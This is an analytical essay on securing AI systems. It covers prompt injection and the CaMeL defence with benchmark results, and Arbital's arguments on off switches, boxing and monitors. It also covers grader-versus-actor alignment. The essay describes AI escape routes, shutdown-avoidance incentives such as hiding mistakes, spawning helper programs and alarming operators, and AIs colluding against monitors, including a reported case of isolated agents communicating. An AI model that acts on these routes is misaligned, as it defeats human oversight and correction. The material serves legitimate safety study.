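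The attackers began the trial already past Linux's own safeguards, such as passwords and file permissions. If the standard requires every safeguard to hold, the design had failed before the test started, but if it requires only that the system as a whole hold, the design passed, at least for an attacker with those abilities and a threat model in which the harm is losing control of the aircraft.

That definition of harm leaves out the damage a hijacked program can do through false output. Whoever controls the camera's partition can presumably send false pictures to the ground, and an operator who steers by them might fly the helicopter into danger. The kernel can stop a hijacked program from interfering with other programs, but it can't ensure that the program's output is true.

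### An email request, step by step

An AI agent that handles someone's email has a similar problem, because anyone can write to it. The agent's language model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of words, so it may obey an instruction a stranger put in an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr says models have improved at telling instructions from data but are still far from reliable. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections is useless for security, because attackers look for the other 1%.

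Tramèr helped design CaMeL, a system meant to stay secure even if the model reading the emails is fooled. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and it seemed an important advance to Schneier in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025). In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

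1. The planning model reads the request but never sees the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has another model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send or delete anything. The worst it can do is return the wrong address.
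4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, a short function that inspects the labels. If the recipient is someone the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

In CaMeL, the labels are called capabilities. They record where a piece of data came from and who may have it, unlike seL4's capabilities, which authorize a program to act.

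Willison had proposed the division between the two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the division alone fixes which actions the agent takes but not the data it uses in them, so Bob's message would still have gone to a planted address. The labels and policies prevent this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses "control flow integrity" for protecting the choice of actions and "data flow security" for protecting the data used in them. It adds that policies are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

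Any trained resistance a model has to injected instructions is also a safeguard. CaMeL allows for its failure in the quarantined model, much as HACMS allowed for the failure of Linux's passwords in the camera's partition.

### What the design blocks, and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and 629 test cases in which a planted instruction is meant to divert the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. By the benchmark's count, two injections succeeded against CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that one was a false alarm, because the benchmark's text matching counted the agent's word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent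 to make whatever payment a document called for, and the attacker controlled that document.

Garby and colleagues also worked out how much the division between the models achieves without the labels. They sorted the banking suite's 144 pairs of a user task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance generally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the actions the attacker needs, and only the rules on data can stop the attack.

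Those rules can stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks off, some injections got through. None did with the checks on, but the agent completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without them. They report that a rival system with comparable policies dropped from 15 to 8 of 21 Slack tasks, and its designers concluded that many of the tasks require data flows "no secure policy would admit". If that is right, better engineering won't recover those tasks, because what the user asked for is unsafe under the policy.

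In another rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests agents on open-ended tasks in changing environments, ran CaMeL with four models and recorded no successful attacks and no completed tasks with any of them. The attack figure means little there, because an agent that does nothing would also stop every attack. CaMeL's failure on these tasks is to be expected, since its planning model has to write its program before it sees what the tools return.

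These figures are much lower than the original 77%. Different models and test setups probably explain some of the difference, and the policy settings some of the rest. Such designs deliberately give up some capability. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes researchers who recommend a family of them because they stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". OpenBSD's developers made the same trade-off when they gave up most of what Ubuntu can do.

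### Secure agents in an insecure system

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Many newer systems have a coordinating agent that delegates work to specialized ones, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee doesn't survive in these systems even if every agent runs CaMeL. The coordinator may receive untrusted text from a database agent, handle it correctly as data, and then include it in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats those instructions as its user's own words, so the distinction between instructions and data is lost when the text passes between them.

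Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. In any hierarchy of two or more agents, if some agent has a tool that returns untrusted data and users can ask for the usual combinations of tool calls, that data can shape an agent's plan. If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, some request will make it call the tool and then give the subordinate an instruction that depends on the result. If it has only a superior, some request will make the superior collect the result and use it to write the agent's next instruction.

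This shows that the component reading is not simply the stricter of the two. Every agent met its own guarantee, and the system still failed. The guarantee assumed that instructions came from a trusted user, and nobody had checked whether the other agents ensured this. In attack-tree terms, a branch was missing, and testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed it.

The repair, called multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels to send each other instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models.

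| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that good models will make such designs unnecessary, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and people who adapt their attacks to the target have had some success against every leading model tested. Zero successes in 949 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or one in 250. At that rate, an attacker with a few thousand tries would succeed. The reason to expect more of multi-CaMeL is the argument that untrusted text can't reach the planning model. The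 test results are consistent with that argument but don't prove it.

The loss in task success seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two by less than one further point.

### What still has to hold

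In both designs the attacker can have one part outright, and the harm then depends on a fairly short list of others.

| Design | What the attacker may control | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | The camera software and the Linux system under it | The kernel, boot code and hardware; the permissions given to each partition; the flight software |
| Email agent | The emails, and the quarantined model that reads them | The plan, the interpreter, the labels on data sources, the written policy and, where the policy calls for it, the user's approval |

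CaMeL's interpreter serves as Anderson's reference monitor, but it came without a proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. Garby and colleagues found specific gaps. For example, the interpreter's labels track what a program does with a secret but miss what the program reveals by *not* taking a step. The interpreter also runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks.

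They therefore built a small language in which every value carries a label, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that secrets and untrusted data can't influence results they shouldn't. The theorem still allows a program to reveal a little by failing to finish. The proofs are about the same interpreter that calls the language model. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

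Both failures were on the task where CaMeL had also failed, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a document calls for. The language has an operation for marking untrusted data as trusted, and the agent had used it on the attacker's document. Without that operation, the attack fails, but the agent can't complete the task either. Garby and colleagues regard this as the limit of any defence based on where data comes from, since someone would have to judge whether the document's contents were suspicious.

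Other successors add checks on things that CaMeL's labels don't record. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machinery maintenance. It checks whether a value is physically plausible for the machine, regardless of where the value came from. This check can be used alongside CaMeL's because the two catch different errors. But the plausibility check depends on a calibrated model of the machine to catch the errors it is meant to catch.

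Somebody also has to write the policies and label the data sources correctly, and the proof about the interpreter assumes both. When the policies don't settle whether to allow an action, the user decides. Willison is nervous about this because people who have to approve many actions start approving everything. He mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a user wrongly approves one malicious request in 50. An attacker who can trigger 200 requests then has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Approvals are a reasonable backstop, but CaMeL's security depends on them in the cases where it uses them, because nothing else will stop the action.

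### The falling cost of proof

Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years. At that rate, few organizations could verify much more than a kernel. Language models are changing this because they can now write machine-checkable proofs.

A proof checker goes through every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The AI can stay outside the trusted computing base, like the network that delivers a signed message. People do have to examine the statement that the proof establishes. If an AI proved that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, that would be valuable, but it would be a much weaker statement than seL4's, which covers everything the kernel's C code does.

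Proofs that take little work to produce loosen Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small, because more code is now small enough to check. They could also make the component reading more practical for software, because designers could verify parts that they would once have had to isolate and treat as untrusted. They don't make the user's approvals more reliable or settle which policy to write.

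### Permitted actions that do harm

Both designs separate a part that may be compromised from parts that are assumed to be trustworthy. CaMeL's threat model treats the user's request as trusted, and the planning model is safe from injection because it reads nothing else. In AI alignment, the worry is that the planning model itself has the wrong aims. CaMeL would then run a harmful plan as long as each step complied with the policy.

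Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) report a mild version of this in *CaMeLoT*. They asked a model to write plans for an assistant that responds to security alerts. In one request, the user said that a colleague suspected a computer was compromised and told the assistant to disconnect the computer without the required approval. The resulting plan broke the organization's rules, but a simplified version of CaMeL didn't flag it because it involved no untrusted data. In a related test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the simplified CaMeL caught only the one that misused untrusted data. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't enforce, so the score is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

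Their own system, CaMeLoT, caught all seven unsafe plans. Before anything runs, it translates the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and checks the diagram against rules about the order of events. A rule can require approval before a computer is disconnected, or require that every ticket the assistant opens is eventually resolved or passed to a person. The second kind of rule matters because a monitor that only examines actions as they happen can't flag a missing action. One of the unsafe plans, for example, did its damage by never disconnecting the compromised machine.

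Richer rules therefore let a monitor prevent more harms, but only those that somebody has thought of and written down. AIXI's designer, for example, had not foreseen that it would seize its reward signal. A capable AI might also look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover, such as timing or hardware faults, so a threat model for it should probably include them.

The helicopter has another advantage that an AI system may lack. The engineers could give up on the camera because the helicopter flies without it. They could not have given up on the flight software, because software that can fly the helicopter can also crash it. An AI that does research or manages a company's computers is more like the flight software, since the authority it needs for the job is also enough to do damage.

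Confinement still limits that damage. Garby and colleagues' theorem implies that even a fully compromised planning model can do no more than the trusted tools allow, provided the plan doesn't declare untrusted data trustworthy. If the only dangerous tool is one that pays up to $100 a day to approved suppliers, the most that anyone can lose in a month is about $3,000. But it is hard to set a similar limit for an agent that writes software or advises people, because the same tool can deliver both good and bad advice.

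## The off switch and the containment building: which safeguard the plan may rely on

It is hard to cap the damage from an AI that writes software or gives advice, so its designers may have to rely on what it tries to do. Yudkowsky goes further in short articles on Arbital, where he wants designers to rely on the AI's goals even if they could also confine it. According to the *Non-adversarial principle*, people and an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can handle most kinds of problem) should by design never come into conflict. Designers of an off switch should therefore first ask how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist, and think about guarding the switch later. "Wants" is shorthand here for what the AI favours when it searches for plans that lead to some result.

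The rule rests on the fact that programmers choose all the code the computer runs, at least indirectly if the AI rewrites itself. If they build an AI that looks for a way onto the Internet and then cut every connection, they are using computing power on a search that they hope will fail. Arbital compares this to putting a tiny refrigerator in a toaster to cool the toast. Worse, they can't be confident the search will fail, since the AI may consider a kind of route they never imagined. It might, for instance, vary its use of memory so that the chips give off mobile-phone signals, or talk an operator into letting it out. Engineers can guard against both of these routes because somebody has already thought of them. On this principle, the search itself is a mistake, whatever it finds, which is why the alignment researcher Alex Turner could later use the principle against designs in which one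 part of an AI searches for plans that another part will rate highly.

### A fortress with a proof

*AI safety mindset*, an Arbital article, includes a story about how containment fails. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only when it receives the right password. He proves mathematically that it never performs the action without the password and replies only "Yep" or "Nope". He puts the machine running it in a locked room rigged with explosives and chooses a password of 20 random characters.

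A cryptographer then explains how to get the password by timing the replies. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. A password of 20 characters, each one of 95, has 95²⁰, or about 3.6 × 10³⁹, possible values. An attacker who can measure the delay needs to test at most 95 candidates for each position, or 1,900 in total. Even if network noise means he must repeat every test 10,000 times, he needs only 19 million attempts, and the builder hasn't limited how fast he can make them. The builder's proofs are correct, but they don't cover how long the program takes to reply.

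Schneier once distinguished cryptography that stops your kid sister from cryptography that stops major governments. Both kinds face human attackers, and Arbital adds a third kind of security, which stops a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky considers such security unobtainable and says that people who had it would find it very hard to know that they did. If the fate of the world depended on an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, a security professional asked to provide it should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

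The fortress story shows only that a careful builder can overlook a channel, and the standard remedy is to make every reply take the same time. The claim that no containment could hold a superintelligence depends instead on the AI being roughly as far beyond people in ability as people are beyond mice. The claim seems plausible for an AI with unrestricted communication, because the people reading its messages have no security guarantees. It is less obvious for an AI that can send out only a few bits, and Yudkowsky concedes that a system limited to 20 timed bits would come closer to being secure.

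### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by how they deal with the AI's goals.

| Approach | Example: the Internet | Example: the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Directing: the AI wants the right thing in this area | It has full access and uses it well | It wants its operators to be able to switch it off |
| Limiting: the AI doesn't think or act in this area | It ignores a new connection because nobody has approved that area | It makes no plans that involve the switch |
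| Opposing: people try to stop the AI from doing the wrong thing | Engineers disconnect its computers and put them in a cage that blocks radio signals | A big red lever cuts the electricity |

The plan may rely on directing and limiting the AI, with measures that oppose it serving only as backstops. Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* tells designers to start as if the opposing measures didn't exist, so that these don't distract them from designing an AI that is safe however much power it has. Despite the title, the AI need not be benevolent. An AI indifferent to people would qualify if it reliably stayed out of every area where its goals could make it dangerous.

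### What the switch requires

Suppose an AI has the task of fetching coffee, and its operators have a button that suspends it to disk. For them to rely on the button, according to Arbital, the AI must meet five conditions:

1. It wants the button to exist.
2. It wants the button's state to reflect whatever the operators currently decide.
3. It doesn't want to influence that decision in either direction.
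4. It wants to go into suspension after somebody presses the button.
5. It doesn't want anything besides an orderly suspension to happen, or not to happen, afterwards.

The alternative is an AI that never thinks about the button. This requires that its other models of the world never come to reflect the button's existence, or at least that its plans ignore any part of those models that does.

Both approaches run into the problem that an AI can't fetch coffee while it is suspended. Almost any other goal also gives an AI a reason to keep running, which is an example of what alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. If designers rule out one way of staying on, the search tends to find the most similar way they forgot to rule out.

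For example, suppose an AI scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for failing, and expects to succeed nine times in ten. Staying on is then worth 0.9. If the designers add a bonus for having an off button, the AI keeps the button but stops people from pressing it, since a press would still lower its expected score by 0.9.

The designers might then give the AI a score of *s* for shutting down when the operators want it to. If *s* is below 0.9, the AI does better when the operators don't want it to shut down, so it has a reason to hide its mistakes from them. Arbital describes this case. In the opposite case, where *s* is above 0.9, the AI gains by alarming the operators until they press the button. Only *s* = 0.9 removes both incentives, and only until the AI's prospects change. If the café closes and the chance of getting coffee falls to 0.2, the AI would do much better by shutting down and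 scoring 0.9.

The designers could make *s* follow the AI's own estimate exactly, an approach researchers call utility indifference. But an AI that scores the same either way has no reason to repair the button's wire if it breaks, so this approach doesn't secure the first condition. Arbital also mentions a proposal of this kind that wasn't reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to modify itself might not keep the arrangement.

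If designers reward the suspension itself and coffee still counts after the AI is off, the AI scores highest by starting a second program to fetch the coffee and then shutting down as agreed. Designers also can't easily keep the AI from learning about the button, because the best explanation of what it observes includes one. Even if it couldn't represent buttons, it might notice that its runs end soon after a person walks to a certain wall, and begin to plan around that.

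Designers want the AI to search widely for ways to get coffee, but by default a wide enough search also includes ways to avoid being suspended. *Non-adversarial principle* therefore calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

The button is there in case the AI's other goals are wrong. Write G for a fault in those goals and D₁ to D₅ for failures of the five conditions. Then

Harm = G·(D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅)

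if pressing the button in time would prevent the harm. Every minimal cut set pairs G with one of the conditions, so on paper no single fault is load-bearing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the six faults has a 10% chance of being present and that they are independent. At least one of the five conditions then fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the button lowers the risk of harm from 10% to about 4%.

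But the conditions are also facts about the AI's goals, and they come from the same designers and training process. A mistake that spoils the goals about coffee may well spoil the goals about the button. If one of the conditions always fails when G does, the risk is back to 10%. The lever that cuts the electricity doesn't depend directly on the AI's goals, though an AI that wanted to stay on might try to disable it.

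### Concrete around the reactor

A nuclear power plant has a concrete containment building in case the core melts, but nobody thinks the building makes an expected meltdown acceptable. Similarly, Arbital advises designers to keep an AI disconnected from the Internet during development, but to assume that it will get access anyway and make it safe in that case.

If the AI tries to escape, the designers should be astonished even if the box holds, and they should find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Even imperfect monitoring is therefore useful. A monitor that detects one escape attempt in five would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts, and a single detection would be enough to show that the AI's goals are faulty. An AI that knew about the monitor might avoid it, so the absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence than an alarm.

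Under this rule, boxes and monitors needn't be unbeatable, and safety depends almost entirely on the AI's goals. It is not obvious which reading of the security standard this is. Let G now stand for any fault in the AI's goals that would lead to harm if nothing stopped it, and B for the failure of every backstop. Harm then requires both, written G·B, and the system reading requires only that no attack cause both. Yudkowsky has designers assume B from the start, which reduces the formula to G.

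The rule is therefore the system reading combined with a threat model in which every backstop fails. If he is right that nothing can contain a superintelligence, that threat model is accurate for a superintelligence, and the rule adds nothing to the system reading. For a weaker AI that a box could hold, the rule excludes designs that the system reading would allow, just as Coral's demand for an unassailable primary defence did with passwords. Either way, in practice the rule looks like the component reading applied to a single component, which nobody yet knows how to build.

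The reactor comparison explains the attitude well, but it is weak support for giving the backstop no credit. When about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept most of the radioactive material in, and it would be odd to leave that out of an estimate of the danger to the plant's neighbours. The better argument for ignoring the backstop is that an AI with the wrong goals might look for the weakest part of its box, which molten fuel can't do. The credit the box deserves should then depend on how capable the AI is.

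Another way to oppose an AI is to have other AIs watch it. According to Arbital, people who suggest this seldom consider how the AIs might work together to defeat the scheme. It cites formal results on cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, as a reason to expect that very capable AIs could coordinate. The simpler assumption that the AIs can't communicate can also fail. The independent evaluator METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another during a July 2026 evaluation were communicating. A safety argument that counted those agents as independent checks would have had a false premise.

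### Unlimited power and seven planets

If the designers may not rely on the box, they need another way to specify what the AI's goals must withstand. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last revised in April 2016, proposes an extreme requirement. The AI should remain aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the designers can foresee that it might act destructively in that situation, they should treat this as a bug. The threat model therefore includes every level of knowledge and power that the AI could reach.

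The AI can pass by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself until people have looked into it. It doesn't have to use its new power well. Arbital also recommends that the AI carry out only the kinds of plan its users have approved, instead of avoiding the kinds they have prohibited. New options that nobody foresaw are then off limits until the users approve them, whereas a list of prohibitions would allow them all.

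The test keeps the plan from relying on the designers' guesses about what the AI can't know or do. They may still use such guesses for the backstops. They first design an AI that should be safe however powerful it becomes, then assume that this design has failed and add barriers that might stop an AI with realistic abilities.

Yudkowsky justifies worrying about a situation that will never arise by describing a space probe whose operating system would crash if seven planets lined up. He writes that NASA wouldn't launch the probe with this flaw even if no such alignment were due during the mission. The crash shows that the code handles some general case wrongly, and the alignment is only the instance that somebody noticed. For example, the program might divide by the angle between two planets, which is zero when they line up. A faulty sensor that reported the same position for both planets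 would also produce a zero, and that could happen any day. Arbital compares this with OpenBSD's attitude to crashes.

The example is convincing when the strange case and some ordinary case share a cause, and when the repair takes little effort. Neither condition is guaranteed when the strange case is an omnipotent AI. Engineers normally state the conditions a machine must survive, and they don't consider a space probe defective because it would melt inside the Sun. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that engineers know how hot the probe will get, but can't put a trustworthy upper limit on an advanced AI's abilities. That is a good reason for a wide margin, but it justifies an infinite one only if designing for every level of power is easier than agreeing on a limit. Pausing whenever the AI gains an unapproved ability may be such a case, since the same rule covers small and large gains, provided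 the detector works for both.

### Premises that carry the weight

Designers can't drop a doubtful assumption until they notice that they are making it. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* advises them to mark the important claims in their arguments about safety plans, so that people can examine each one separately. For example, a designer might tell a critic that a boxed AI can't send messages out because it has no network cable and the cage blocks radio. The designer should then mark both claims as important. Otherwise people tend to lose track of them, and the plan comes to depend on claims that nobody has checked.

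The advice comes with a warning about what Yudkowsky calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, in which someone makes a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, but the true figure could be much higher if the premises tend to be true together, or if the plan can work without some of them. A fair comparison also lists the premises of the critic's claim, which requires the AI to want to send messages, find a way to send them, and reach somebody who can act on them.

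A reader of *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asked whether the test requires an AI built from many interacting subsystems to stay safe if one subsystem becomes omniscient and the others don't. Another participant calls this reader "Paul", so he was probably Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has often debated Yudkowsky. He thought such safety would be nice to have but ambitious. He expected the AI systems designing new AI systems to notice any large gaps in ability between subsystems, and he thought designers could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be for the system to stay safe.

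Yudkowsky replied that the system should be safe in that case, because its designers should have made it detect when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B. It could then limit A or suspend itself. He asked what mechanism would otherwise keep the system safe. The other participant pointed out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

Yudkowsky's remedy fits the system reading, although his "yes" sounds like the component reading. He asks that the whole system stop before the gap matters, not that B withstand a vastly superior A or that A be harmless by itself with unlimited knowledge. Safety then depends on a detector noticing gaps rather than on an estimate of how fast they open. Christiano's position, if the comment is his, also depends on an assumption, which is that the AI systems doing the design work will notice a dangerous gap and respond to it.

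### Which failures resemble attacks?

The longer objections under *AI safety mindset* are probably Christiano's too, although the only clue in the comments themselves is that the writer mentions his own mild disagreements with MIRI. He accepts that designers should assume a system built to maximize something might maximize it very well. He considers it much more speculative to assume that training which achieves anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence, and says the article defends only the modest assumption while relying on both. He separates two problems:

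- Designers optimize a system for X, get X, and regret it.
- Designers optimize a system for X, but get a system that pursues some other goal, Y.

Arbital has an example of the former. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. But it would get far more reward by building devices that send it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, since data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. The standard example of the latter is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things.

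The critic agreed that systems might come to pursue Y, perhaps even generally, but denied that this was much like defending against an attacker. Yudkowsky replied that both problems call for a cryptographer's habits. To foresee that someone will regret getting X, a designer has to search the possible outcomes as thoroughly as the AI will and, after each patch, ask what the AI would do next. A system that pursues Y may also pretend to pursue X. Closing the known gaps between X and Y doesn't show that no others remain, just as fixing known security holes doesn't show that a program is secure. He thought designers should write down why they believe the remaining gap is small enough and let other people attack the reasoning.

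Yudkowsky's security analogy fits a finished system that hides its goals, because such a system chooses its behaviour to pass its testers' tests. The analogy fits training less well. Errors in training aren't directed at fooling anyone, and the danger is that one of them produces a system that deceives its testers. Training therefore needs a very low rate of such errors, which is closer to what the builders of a space probe need than to what a cryptographer needs. But once an error has produced a deceptive system, the designers may not get a chance to correct it.

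The critic's other objection is about priorities. Some proposals for controlling AI would fail because they make it 100 times as expensive to run, or because they work only if AI develops in a way that looks unlikely. Others have subtler flaws that trouble people with a security mindset. Researchers who work on one kind of flaw have less time for the other, so more caution about subtle flaws can raise the chance of failing for a mundane reason. He wrote that MIRI could justify giving the subtle flaws priority only by showing that ignoring them means certain failure, or that they are easier to fix or more likely than the mundane ones.

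As an invented example, suppose a proposal has a 20% chance of being practical and, if practical, an 80% chance of being secure. Its chance of success is 16%. Raising the chance that it is practical by ten percentage points gives 24%, while raising the chance that it is secure by ten points gives only 18%. This calculation assumes that the two failures are equally bad. An impractical proposal might do less harm, since nobody uses it, but the difference is limited because developers who can't afford the safe design will probably build a cheaper one.

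The critic preferred to look for workable approaches first and become stricter once researchers understood which ones were practical. He guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. This order requires enough time to strengthen a practical design before anyone builds a dangerous AI with it. He expected there to be enough time because he found MIRI's claims about future AI progress, especially about a very rapid rise in AI abilities, "pretty implausible".

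## The plan evaluator: must an AI's values survive its own search?

Much of Arbital's advice concerns an AI that searches through possible plans and carries out the best one it finds, so its designers need some way to define "best". In one proposal, an actor suggests plans, a grader scores them, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest score. If the designers want diamonds, a common toy goal in this debate, the grader might predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. The grader can be a formula inside the AI's own planning code and need not be a separate program that the actor could tamper with. The dispute is about a finished AI whose decisions aim at high scores, not about using a grader to *train* an AI.

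If the grader rates some plan far too highly, an actor searching for high scores is searching for that plan, even though nobody has attacked the system and the actor is doing exactly what its designers asked. The grader therefore seems to need adversarial robustness against the rest of the AI. Researchers disagree about whether all of an AI's values need this robustness, or only values built as a grader that scores an actor's plans.

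### How a search selects for errors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that plans yield 100 diamonds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The grader's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 10, and both the yields and the errors follow a bell curve. The plan with the top score tends to be good, but the grader also tends to have overrated it. On average, half of the amount by which its score exceeds 100 is real and half is error.

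Now add a rarer fault. One plan in a million fools the grader completely, scoring 10,000 and yielding no diamonds at all.

| Plans searched at random | Average top score, ordinary plans | Diamonds that plan yields | Chance of meeting a fooling plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 111 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 154 | 127 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 169 | 134 | 63% |

The ordinary errors make the AI too optimistic but do little harm. The amount by which it overestimates its plans roughly triples from the first row to the last, yet it still gets more diamonds by searching more. The fooling plan reverses this, because the AI chooses it whenever the search finds it. An AI that considers a million plans gets about 49 diamonds on average, while one that stops at 10,000 gets about 126.

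Decision theorists call this overstatement the optimizer's curse, and those who named it proposed discounting high estimates according to how noisy they are. Here the AI should halve each score's distance from 100. That turns 154 into 127, which is exactly right, but it turns the fooling plan's 10,000 into 5,050, so that plan still wins. The discount works only if the designers know how the grader errs, and Arbital objects that a wide enough search will also find any mistakes in their understanding of those errors.

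Random search is also the mildest case. An actor that understood the grader could directly construct a plan that fools it, much as an attacker who understands a buffer overflow can write the input that triggers it.

### Turner's alternative

Alex Turner argued in three linked essays from late 2022 that designers should abandon this arrangement instead of trying to perfect the grader. The last of them is *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*.

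Turner first argues that a grader able to withstand a very capable actor probably can't be built. Even if the graders were enhanced people who spent 5,000 years studying each plan, they could still be manipulated. Among the astronomically many possible plans, there is presumably one that impairs the judgement of everyone who studies it and gets them to give it an enormous rating. Turner doesn't blame the complexity of human values, because he expects the same failure from a grader for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, provided the actor can search a large space of real-world plans. The difficulty therefore probably comes from the design. He cites the non-adversarial principle in support, since the actor and the grader work against each other.

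His alternative is an AI whose values direct the search instead of being its target. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about working hard, while the second cares only about doing what his mother would *rate* as hard work. They behave alike until the second child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly too highly if they involve being near that teacher. He then works a little less and spends more time in the gym. If he became far cleverer than she is, he might discover that his model of her would rate a meaningless scribble on a blackboard at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for the scribble, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

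Turner calls values of the first kind shards, meaning influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of a few thousand small rules, one of which makes a hungry person's mouth water at the word "candy". Without that rule, the person would still like candy. Such a rule can be wrong in some situations without much harm, because nothing in the person searches for those situations.

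The argument assumes an AI that can predict the effects of its own thinking. Before it searches for plans, an AI that cares about diamonds can consider which kinds of search lead to diamonds. If it searched every conceivable plan for the one it scored highest, it would probably find one that fooled it and yielded few diamonds. It will therefore do something more useful, such as studying how to make them. Turner grants that a plan could still fool such an AI, but he doesn't expect the AI to choose a plan in order to fool itself.

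He also imagines Nate Soares of MIRI objecting that an AI considers more options as it gets smarter, which brings the original problem back. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds won't want to become clever in a way that deludes it. His imaginary Soares points out that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner replies that the AI would have advantages in doing so, and he expects it to succeed.

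### Does the problem go away or move?

This reasoning applies only if Turner's AI already cares about diamonds. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that Turner had hidden the conflict by describing only the parts of the AI, which don't fight each other, and leaving out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds as he understands them, and his AI ends up wanting diamonds as *it* understands them. If the two concepts differ, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, and the programmer will consider it an exploit. Using shards instead of a grader means the programmer's concept can differ from the AI's rather than from the grader's.

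Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, put the same worry in terms of selection. Any useful AI has to choose its plans very selectively, so what it selects them for matters. He asked why the mother in Turner's story wouldn't get a child whose values are almost right, such as one who values difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Turner had compared an AI that can trick its grader to one whose values came out as intended, but Shah thought the fair comparison was to one whose values came out slightly wrong.

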